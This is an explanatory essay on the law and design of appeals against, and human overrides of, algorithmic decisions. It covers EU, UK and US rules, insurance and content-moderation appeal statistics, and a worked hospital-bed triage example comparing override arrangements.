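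A second ruling, in February 2025, made the right to contest easier to use. An Austrian mobile-phone company had refused a customer a cheap contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Patient B, for example, might be told that she would have had the bed if A had not received a point for his job.

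In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the proposal as a move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22.

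In May, the Council of the EU (2026) produced a later draft that would keep the right not to be subject to such decisions but make one exception easier to use. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company would have to choose the least intrusive one. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October, but talks can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

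### Overseers and explanations

The EU's AI Act deals with operators as well as affected persons. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that a human overseer can understand their limits and stay alert to automation bias. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so it would probably cover the system that scored A and B.

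Article 14 doesn't specify the grounds for an override. A hospital could apparently buy a system that lets the officer reverse its output with one click, but still forbid her from doing so on moral grounds, as the University of Pittsburgh's policy does.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly and adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't require the organisation to change the decision, but the explanation may give the person grounds to challenge it under another law.

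Articles 14 and 86 of the EU AI Act don't offer much practical help yet, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the agreement behind the delay. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from Article 14, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before those dates either.

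### Britain and the American states

The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can automate significant decisions without first showing consent, a contract or a specific legal authority, but they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive information such as health data, so a British hospital would gain little new freedom to automate triage.

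The United States has no general federal right to contest an automated decision, and the broadest state rules have not yet taken effect. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have let people correct wrong data and appeal adverse decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that keeps a right to correction and human review. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

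California's privacy regulator has given businesses until the same date to comply with its rules on automated decisions. People will be able to opt out of automation for significant decisions, unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to change the result. The rules cover decisions that technology makes without real human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, consider it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

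California also has narrower rules. A 2026 law concerns dismissals decided by AI alone. How much it helps workers will depend on how closely a manager has to examine a case before approving the AI's decision. Under another law, in force since January 2025, a state-regulated health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a qualified clinician, rather than AI, makes that decision. The law can't guarantee that the clinician will examine each case carefully.

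None of this gives the daughter a right to make a developer reconsider its chatbot's moral advice. The AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and the GDPR lets her have inaccurate data about herself corrected. Neither rule helps if she thinks the chatbot's advice gives too little weight to loyalty to a parent. The law would regulate the chatbot more strictly if the hospital used it to rank patients, because its answer could then affect who got treatment.

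Even where a right to contest applies, using it may not change the values behind a decision. Article 22 does not specify the grounds for contesting a decision, so B's brother could argue that an address should never count. But a reviewer who applies the hospital's policy could listen to him and still uphold the score. He would have a stronger case if he could show that the weighting unlawfully discriminated against a protected group, because the reviewer could then judge the policy itself against a legal standard.

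### How often patients appeal

The most detailed figures on people using a right of appeal come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive government-funded health cover. The plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the published figures don't separate denials that involved AI from the rest.

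*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of those. That comes to roughly 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 succeeded at least in part, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

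Success varies by type of care. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests from June 2024 to move patients from hospital to other facilities. PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care, summarises the findings on skilled nursing facilities, and HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports those on rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers non-urgent requests made to the largest insurers in 2025.

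| Requests to Medicare Advantage plans | Denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prior authorisation, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Rehabilitation facility, June 2024 | 54% | Not reported | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | Not reported | 36% |
| Non-urgent requests, largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | Not reported | 67% |

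The last row covers fewer insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't show that appeals became less successful in 2025. The outcome also depends heavily on the company. In the 2025 figures, Centene overturned more than 90% of appealed denials, while Kaiser Permanente overturned 40%.

Appealing can put patients at risk even when they win. According to HealthDay, patients usually wait in hospital while the insurer considers an appeal about where they should go next, often for five or six days, and the longer stay raises their risk of infections and falls.

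### Why the reversal rate isn't the error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied, so the first row does not show that four in five denials are wrong. Doctors are more likely to appeal when they think the patient has a strong case. But some patients with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill or don't know that they can.

The success rate of appeals can be a misleading guide to how many denials were wrong. In 2019, according to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage prior authorisation denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* estimated that 13% of denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. The estimate came from a random sample of 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed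 every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them.

| Per 1,000 denials at the 2019 rates | Number |
|---|---|
| Appealed | 75 |
| Overturned on appeal | A little over 60 |
| Met Medicare's rules, according to the audit | 130 |
| Would be wrong if the reversal rate applied to everyone | More than 800 |

So the reversal rate greatly overstates how often insurers were wrong, at least by the auditors' standard. But counting only successful appeals would miss many errors. Even if all the successful appeals were among the 130 requests that met the rules, nearly 70 others were not corrected on appeal. The number left uncorrected may have been higher, because Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research company, reports that insurers reversed only about 3% of the prior authorisation denials in the audit.

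The comparison is rough, since the audit covered one week and KFF's figures cover a year and more insurers. The two also measure different things. An insurer may overturn a denial because the doctor has now sent a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable given the evidence it had. The auditors instead checked whether the request had met Medicare's rules. They found that some insurers had asked for more documents when the existing records were sufficient, and others had applied extra criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan.

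Without an audit, the appeal figures are weak evidence of the overall error rate. Suppose that in 2024 every reversal corrected an error and every denial upheld on appeal was sound. Appeals would have exposed errors in about 9% of all denials. The 88.5% that nobody appealed could all have been sound or all have been wrong, so the true error rate could have been anywhere from 9% to 98%.

The reversal rate may also depend on what happens after the first appeal. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans and plans sold on the federal health insurance marketplace have no such automatic step, and they overturned 47% and 43% of appealed denials, respectively, in 2025. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that the prospect of outside review may make Medicare Advantage plans examine appeals more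 carefully. If so, a high reversal rate could partly reflect a good appeal system rather than bad first decisions.

Court cases are even more selective, because few people can afford to bring one. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Of the 120 that had ended, 102 succeeded, which Stewart defines as winning a favourable judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. People who obtained evidence about the system won far more often than those who did not, but Stewart warns that this almost certainly reflects which cases reach court. The 85% success rate is no guide to the chances of someone who has just lost a bed by one point.

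### Appeals against content moderation

Insurance appeals depend mostly on medical facts and written coverage rules. Content moderation involves more moral judgment, because online platforms must decide whether a post is hateful, cruel or merely rude. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account has to give reasons and accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, so the platform can't leave them to software alone. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

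According to European Commission figures published in February 2026, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since 2024, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them (nearly 50 million). Platforms make billions of these decisions every year, so users contest only a small share. Contested and uncontested decisions are hard to compare, because many decisions concern spam or advertisements whose owners may never bother to complain.

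Far fewer people take their dispute to an outside body. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. This doesn't mean that platforms are wrong half the time, and not every reversal reflects a judgment on the content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, has decided many cases for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed post.

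The figures also don't distinguish mistakes from moral disagreements. A platform might restore a breastfeeding photograph because its software misread the image, which corrects an error under the existing rule. It might also restore the photograph because a reviewer thought the nudity rule should not apply, which may involve a new judgment about what the rule is for. Unless the platform then applies that judgment to similar photographs, the reversal helps only the person who complained.

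### Can oversight rules protect a bad system?

A law can guarantee human oversight without making decisions better. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others protected human discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that one flaw they shared is that people mostly can't catch errors as the policies expect them to, even with explanations or training.

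The second flaw follows from the first. If lawmakers believe a human will catch the errors, they may approve a system they would otherwise have rejected as inaccurate or unjust. The oversight rule then legitimises the system without making it safe. It also makes the person at the screen a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for the system's errors in place of the agency that bought it and the company that built it.

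This criticism applies to *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a defendant objected to a judge's use of his COMPAS risk score. As Stewart recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court recognised the program's opacity as a significant problem but upheld the score's use. The court reasoned in part that judges could weigh the score against other information and disagree with it. The bail judges' record of overrides shows why that freedom offers limited reassurance.

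Article 22 can give companies an incentive for weak oversight. A company that puts a person in the process may avoid the rule on solely automated decisions, and its customers then lose their right to contest under that article. The guidance on token involvement and the SCHUFA ruling both reduce this incentive, but a customer may struggle to prove how little the employee did.

Defenders of oversight can answer that the evidence is more mixed than Green's first claim suggests. The Allegheny call workers, who could check the records, often resisted scores that were too low. This supports requiring that reviewers have access to independent information more than it supports merely requiring a human reviewer. Green would accept the distinction, since he wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

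In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. His recommended measures include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, having several people decide together, limiting how long they serve, and letting courts review what they do. These measures would make it harder for an agency to use one powerless employee as cover for a bad system. They would also cost more, and a hospital that has to fill a bed within 90 minutes could not use all of them for each patient.

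Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy, such as giving B's brother a hearing. That is a good reason to have an overseer, but not to tell the public that her presence makes the system safe. Green's criticism applies less directly to rights held by the affected person, because an appellant can bring outside information about errors that an overseer may miss when nothing on her screen points to them. Such a right can still legitimise a bad system if officials cite it as proof of fairness while few people manage to use it.

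Green proposes instead moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its plan for human oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. This suits the moral part of a recommendation well, because the public could debate whether an address should count before it affects who gets a bed. But a review held in advance can't reveal that patient A has retired, so the hospital would still need a way for someone to report it.

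## How should appeals and overrides work when the stakes are high?

Anyone who knows that patient A has retired needs a way to tell the hospital before A gets the bed. The procedure's designers must decide who may object, what they may object to, how much they must prove, who hears the objection and how quickly, and what happens to the bed in the meantime. Hospitals preparing for ventilator shortages faced the same choices, though no AI was involved, and their published policies are the closest precedent for the case of A and B.

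### Who may challenge, and about what?

The people affected by a decision may not be able to see the mistake they would need to challenge. B lost the bed because of an error in A's record, which the hospital can't show to B's brother without breaching A's privacy. A's family could correct the record, but they have little reason to because the error helps A. So the hospital should also let nurses and treating doctors report errors in any patient's score. The University of Pittsburgh's policy keeps treating doctors out of triage decisions to make those decisions more objective and to spare the doctors distress and conflicting commitments. Those are reasons to stop a doctor from choosing between patients, but they don't count against letting her report a wrong fact.

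Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes about what they would need in order to challenge a decision. Each read a fictional letter in which their city told them it had used an AI system in its search for illegal holiday rentals and had found that their home was one. In the scenario, they faced a penalty of up to €21,750 and had six weeks to object by telephone. The researchers modelled the case on a system that Amsterdam had planned but not put into use.

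All 21 participants first wanted to know why the city had flagged them. An information sheet listed what had raised their risk score, such as +3.87 for the street and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous, but not what they had supposedly done. One participant asked for the concrete reason and added, "Don't give me these numbers."

What people wanted to contest depended on their situation. An owner with a licence could produce it. Someone who had never rented out the home would have to prove that no rental had taken place, and some participants began to question the AI system itself only in this situation. They thought a group could challenge it more successfully than one person, because several people with the same complaint could show a pattern of errors. Many also felt that correcting the system's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it would take.

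The study was small, the accusation was imaginary, and everyone interviewed was a potential target of enforcement. Neighbours who had reported an illegal rental might have wanted a procedure harder to use. Still, collective challenges suit moral objections well, because a patients' organisation could spend months disputing the point given for a disadvantaged address, while B's brother has only one evening to do so.

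### How much should a challenger have to prove?

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* distinguishes four levels of contestability according to how strongly the evidence supports reversing a decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan whenever a model's estimate of the risk of default exceeds a threshold:

model's estimate from the details on file > threshold

The levels, from strongest to weakest, are:

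| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can help show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The applicant would in fact have repaid | Relevant facts that the model never considered |
| Epistemic contestability | The true risk for people with the applicant's correct details is below the threshold | Wrong details on file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some possible applicant with similar details | Some explanations that conflict with a sound rule of thumb |
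| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model misestimates the risk for some possible applicant with similar details | Other explanations that conflict with a sound rule of thumb |

A decision can be right at one of the top two levels and wrong at the other. A bank might refuse a loan to an applicant who looks like a bad risk on all the available evidence, but who then wins the lottery and would have repaid. The refusal was wrong in the normative sense, but the bank could not have known that.

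Explanations of a model's output reach only the bottom two levels, even when people combine them with correct intuitions. One common method, LIME, estimates how each detail affects the model's output for cases close to the applicant's. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan would raise the chance of approval. If the applicant is right that a larger loan should lower it, the model is wrong about some cases like hers, but it may still be right about her own.

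A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, has a similar limit. If a trivial change would have turned a refusal into an approval, and the two cases deserve the same answer, one of the answers is wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which. Another method, Anchors, finds a set of details that nearly always produces the same decision in similar cases. If those details should have led to the opposite decision, the model must be wrong about some of those cases, but not necessarily the applicant's. Most models make some errors, so the paper concludes that such findings are too weak to overturn a particular decision.

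Disagreement among models is stronger evidence because it concerns the person's own case. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. Suppose the hospital trains 20 equally accurate models to predict deaths. Thirteen put B's risk at 25–49%, which gives her two penalty points, and seven put it below 25%, which gives her one. With one point she would tie with A and get the bed because she is younger.

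If B belongs in the higher band, seven models are wrong about her. If she belongs in the lower band, thirteen are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. The general rule is:

chance of error ≥ the smaller of the two shares

This assumes that B's details are correct and that the hospital has no good reason to prefer one of the models. The smaller share can't exceed half, so disagreement alone never proves that a decision is more likely wrong than right. Disagreement is a better reason to treat the patients as tied than to declare that the hospital picked the wrong one. In this case, a tie would be enough to give B the bed.

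Wrong details are easier to act on. If B's brother can show that A has retired, and the software recommends B once someone corrects the entry, the hospital can defend the original result only by doubting its own system. A fact that the system left out, such as the vegan patient's thalassaemia, can also show that its answer was wrong, even if every entry was correct. But the challenger then has to explain why that fact matters, because the software has no field for it.

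Huang and Grote require only enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error, which then triggers a review. This standard is more realistic for a family at a bedside, since the hospital holds most of the records and can finish the investigation itself.

They are also cautious about explanations, because many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision and an institution may reveal only the ones that don't embarrass it. A job applicant's race and sex might each make no difference alone but change the result together, so checking one at a time could miss discrimination. With ten suspect characteristics, there would be 1,023 combinations to check.

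Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm sued after employers rejected his job applications on the basis of personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him challenge a rejection. But he would also have needed to show that the result reflected his bipolar disorder and that the disorder didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point.

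Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. The limit protects privacy, because someone with unlimited questions might be able to reconstruct the model or learn about other people. In a hospital, a patient advocate could ask who would get the bed if neither patient's job counted, then investigate A's job without showing his file to B's family. Huang and Grote also recommend asking each person to check their own record for plain errors. That would catch a mistake that hurts A, but A has no incentive to report one that helps him.

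A sensible compromise would be to start a quick review when someone identifies a specific fact or step in the score that might change the result, and to reverse the recommendation only if the reviewer confirms that it does. If any odd explanation could trigger a review, nearly every patient would qualify, and the hospital could no longer limit reviews to the cases most likely to be wrong.

None of the four levels covers the objection that an address shouldn't count. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* uses "normative" to mean correct by the institution's own principles and sets aside disputes about those principles. B's brother could still give the hospital reason to reconsider the weight, for example by describing a kind of patient the drafters overlooked, but the hospital should then review the whole table.

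### Who should hear the challenge?

Most of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed preferred a human reviewer, who they thought could deal with unclear situations and change the result. They wanted someone who would listen and help find a solution, but a few saw the process as a fight. Many wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask questions on their behalf.

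In a conjoint experiment, Lyons and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's university-admissions decision. The options differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick outcome.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people prefer human review because a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm. They suggested that people want control over the process to improve their chances of a good result. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review.

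That finding fits the theory but doesn't settle it, since people who like control may also value being heard. But if the theory is right, B's brother may want a human reviewer for the same reason that A should worry about one. A hospital can reduce that risk by having someone present A's case too, or by having the reviewer decide from two anonymous files. B's brother can still talk to someone who explains the result and passes on any new facts.

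A human reviewer may also make the process seem fairer. The 2023 loan study found no evidence of this, but follow-up research by Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, found a positive effect. Perceptions also depended on the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and where the data came from. She warns against assuming that human involvement must mean that a person makes the final decision.

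Preferably, the person who made the decision should not review the appeal, because she would have to find fault with her own work. Another version of the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources* involves the triage officer in appeals from patients and families. That makes sense if she supplies the records and explains the score, or if the only task is to redo a calculation in front of a witness, but not if she alone judges whether her own clinical impression was right.

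### Does the bed wait?

The University of Pittsburgh's policy allows appeals against a first allocation only for a miscalculated score or a misused tiebreaker. A triage team can check for either error in minutes, which helps to explain the limit. Other problems have to wait for people who aren't deciding who gets a bed, such as the hospital leaders who read the team's reports.

When the hospital proposes to take a bed or ventilator from a patient who is using it, there is more to dispute, and the policy allows appeals on wider grounds. The team is supposed to consider new complications and the treating doctors' views as well as a recalculated score, and to end critical care only if the patient has deteriorated so much that survival is very unlikely. A mistake is especially hard to undo, since the patient may die soon after losing the ventilator.

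These two situations need different rules for what happens while an appeal is pending. A patient who already has a ventilator can keep it during a short appeal, though someone else then waits without one. When a bed is being allocated for the first time, leaving it empty during the appeal would harm both A and B. If the hospital gives A the bed provisionally and B then wins the appeal, it has to move A out.

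Doctors have strong reasons to resist taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to a newcomer with a better prognosis. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law (2015) reports that clinicians advising on the state's ventilator guidelines rejected a proposal that would have allowed this even if the first patient was stable or improving. They thought each patient needed a fair trial of the treatment and a doctor committed to his care. The proposal reminded them of an "ICU war of all-against-all".

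So B's appeal is most useful before A is in the bed. If she wins afterwards, the hospital can correct the scores and give her priority for the next bed, but she may not live long enough to use it. This is partly supported by the University of Pittsburgh's policy, under which the hospital should periodically reassess patients who were refused intensive care as beds become available.

A short deadline doesn't rule out a group decision. When Superstorm Sandy hit New York in 2012, Bellevue Hospital expected to lose power within about two hours. It assembled a committee to assess the patients in intensive care and choose six who would get electricity from a backup generator. This doesn't show that the committee chose well, or that it could have done the same for every bed in a long pandemic.

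Some errors become apparent only much later. New York's advisers drew on a plan from Ontario that would reassess patients after 48 and 120 hours on a ventilator and withdraw it from those who were getting worse. Researchers tested the plan on the records of past patients at two intensive-care units and concluded that it could direct resources to those most likely to benefit. The physician and journalist Sheri Fink pointed out that patients whom the plan would have taken off the ventilator at 120 hours had substantial survival rates if they stayed on it. A family couldn't have discovered this from one relative's file, however long the hospital gave them to appeal.

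### When two policies disagree

The New York guidelines would treat A and B differently. The Task Force wanted access to ventilators to depend only on clinical factors, so A's job and address would not help him, and his age would not count against him. If the clinical score put the two patients in different categories, B would presumably come first. But the score might not separate them, because the Task Force also found that no scoring system could reliably distinguish between similar patients.

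In the University of Pittsburgh's policy, society's debt to essential workers covers grocery clerks and bus drivers as well as doctors. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law replied, in effect, that such a list has no natural end. Ambulance volunteers and relatives who care for disabled people take risks too, and in some communities a long list could leave no ventilators for anyone else, including children. The clinicians also didn't want to appear to be reserving ventilators for people like themselves.

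If two expert groups can study this question for years and reach opposite conclusions, a triage officer shouldn't have to settle it while choosing between two patients at midnight. Both groups' reasons suggest that she should be able to correct the record to show that patient A has retired, but not decide whether bus drivers deserve a point.

The people affected still need a way to challenge the values. New York published draft guidelines in 2007, and public comments, particularly about children, led the Task Force to reconsider whether age should count. Later groups of clinicians also dropped a rule that would have excluded patients who needed dialysis. Those changes applied to everyone, as they should when the objection is to a value. But the revised guidelines came out eight years after the draft, so a hospital using a scoring system in a pandemic would need a panel that could meet within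 days.

### Four ways to handle an override

An institution can let operators override freely, make them record a reason, require a second reviewer to agree, or let the decision stand and audit it later. The table compares these arrangements for a decision like the bed allocation, where an error can kill someone.

| Arrangement | Urgency | Reversibility and who bears the harm | Dispute over a fact | Dispute over a value |
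|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | No delay | No protection for a third party if the officer is wrong | Useful if she has new information | Her values replace the policy's |
| Recorded reason | Adds a minute or two | Little protection now, but someone can trace the harm later | Others can verify the fact | Brings the objection to light |
| Second reviewer | Adds minutes or hours | Best protection before an irreversible step | Useful if the reviewer checks a new source | Two people's values replace the policy's |
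| Later audit | No delay | Too late for this patient, but can protect the next ones | Can find errors that affect many patients | Can send the question to those who set the policy |

It is reasonable to let people freely override an AI's recommendation when a mistake would be small or easy to reverse, or when they would bear the harm themselves. If an Amsterdam parking inspector wrongly cancels a fine, for example, the city loses a little money. A triage officer should have to do more than click a button to override a score, because a wrong override denies a patient a bed.

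Recording a reason takes little time. The hospital could ask for a one-sentence reason in every close case, whichever patient the officer picks, so that the requirement doesn't discourage overrides. An auditor can check a reason like "Called the bus company, A retired in March." If the officer writes only "B looks stronger," the auditor at least learns that the override rested on an impression.

A second reviewer who judges independently can add a lot. In the earlier example, the system was right in 90 cases out of 100 and the officer in 80. They disagreed in 26 cases, and the officer was right in eight of them. Suppose the officer can override the system only if a second physician, who is also right 80% of the time, agrees with her.

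| Second physician | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides allowed | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Judges independently | 6.4 | 3.6 | 92.8 |
| Approves half without thinking, judges the rest independently | 7.2 | 10.8 | 86.4 |
| Approves everything | 8 | 18 | 80 |

Two doctors who are each less accurate than the system can be more accurate than it together, because they seldom make the same mistake. The benefit disappears if the second doctor tends to go along with the first, so she should choose a patient before she hears what the officer or the system recommended. The calculation assumes that everyone's errors are independent, but two doctors reading the same outdated record would probably make the same error.

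For the bed, the hospital could combine these arrangements. The officer could correct a fact as soon as she confirmed it with a reliable source, and would record the correction. An override based on clinical judgment would need a second physician's independent agreement, and if nobody could give it in time, the recommendation would stand. An objection to the values in the table would go to the panel without changing who gets tonight's bed. Auditors would later examine a sample of all decisions, including those nobody questioned.

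The rule that the recommendation stands is the hardest to defend. Sometimes an officer will be right about a patient but unable to find a colleague, and the patient will die. The rule makes sense only while the system picks the right patient more often than officers do when they disagree with it. If the audit shows otherwise, the hospital should make the officer's choice the default.

Other high-stakes decisions would need a different mix. A child-protection agency can stop a needless investigation but may be unable to undo the harm of a wrong dismissal. It could therefore let a worker open an investigation on her own authority but require a second person to agree before she dismisses a report the tool has flagged. That protects children but may put more families through needless investigations, so the agency should make the choice openly.

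### What can a system learn from being overruled?

A record of disagreements can reveal faults in the model as well as outdated files like A's. If doctors keep overriding the risk estimate for patients with one blood disorder, the model's developers can check whether those patients die less often than it predicts. People who contest decisions can also help find faults. Some of the homeowners Yurrita and colleagues interviewed suggested comparing wrongly flagged cases to find the system's recurring errors. Another participant proposed stopping the system from flagging the same person again, which would spare that owner but leave the fault in place for everyone else.

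Training a system to imitate every override, as if each were correct, is dangerous. Software trained on the weaker bail judges' decisions would learn to recommend jail more often for people without a telephone number, though having no number predicted little misconduct. The judges would then override it less often, and the court might take the drop as proof that the software had improved.

A triage system could learn similar patterns from hospital officers' decisions. If officers tend to give way to families who argue, the software might learn to favour patients who have a next of kin on file. If they tend to favour nurses and doctors, its scores could come to include the favouritism that New York's clinicians were anxious to avoid, without anyone having proposed or debated the change.

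The hospital can guard against this by checking overrides against something other than the reviewers' opinions. If an override corrects a patient's recorded job, the hospital can check with the employer. If it rests on a clinical impression, the hospital can see whether patients whom officers judged stronger than their scores survived more often. But the hospital never finds out how patients without a bed would have done with one, so even accurate outcome data can be misleading.

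It can also compare officers. If their shifts give them similar patients and only one officer keeps moving up people with visiting relatives, the pattern probably comes more from her than from the patients. If they all do it, they may have noticed something real or they may share a bias, and the comparison can't show which.

A log of overrides also omits mistakes that nobody noticed, so training on overrides alone would not correct them. An independent panel could find some of these mistakes by reviewing recommendations that users accepted.

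Disagreements about values need separate treatment. Suppose 70 of 100 recorded objections are to counting a patient's address. That is a good reason for the panel to review the question, but the panel shouldn't treat the count as a vote, because the officers who wrote the objections don't represent the city, and patients from poor neighbourhoods may have had nobody to write one for them. If the panel removes the deduction, it should publish the change and its reasons so that people can contest the new table too. If developers instead let the software adjust the weight slightly after each override, the deduction could disappear without anyone having decided to remove it.
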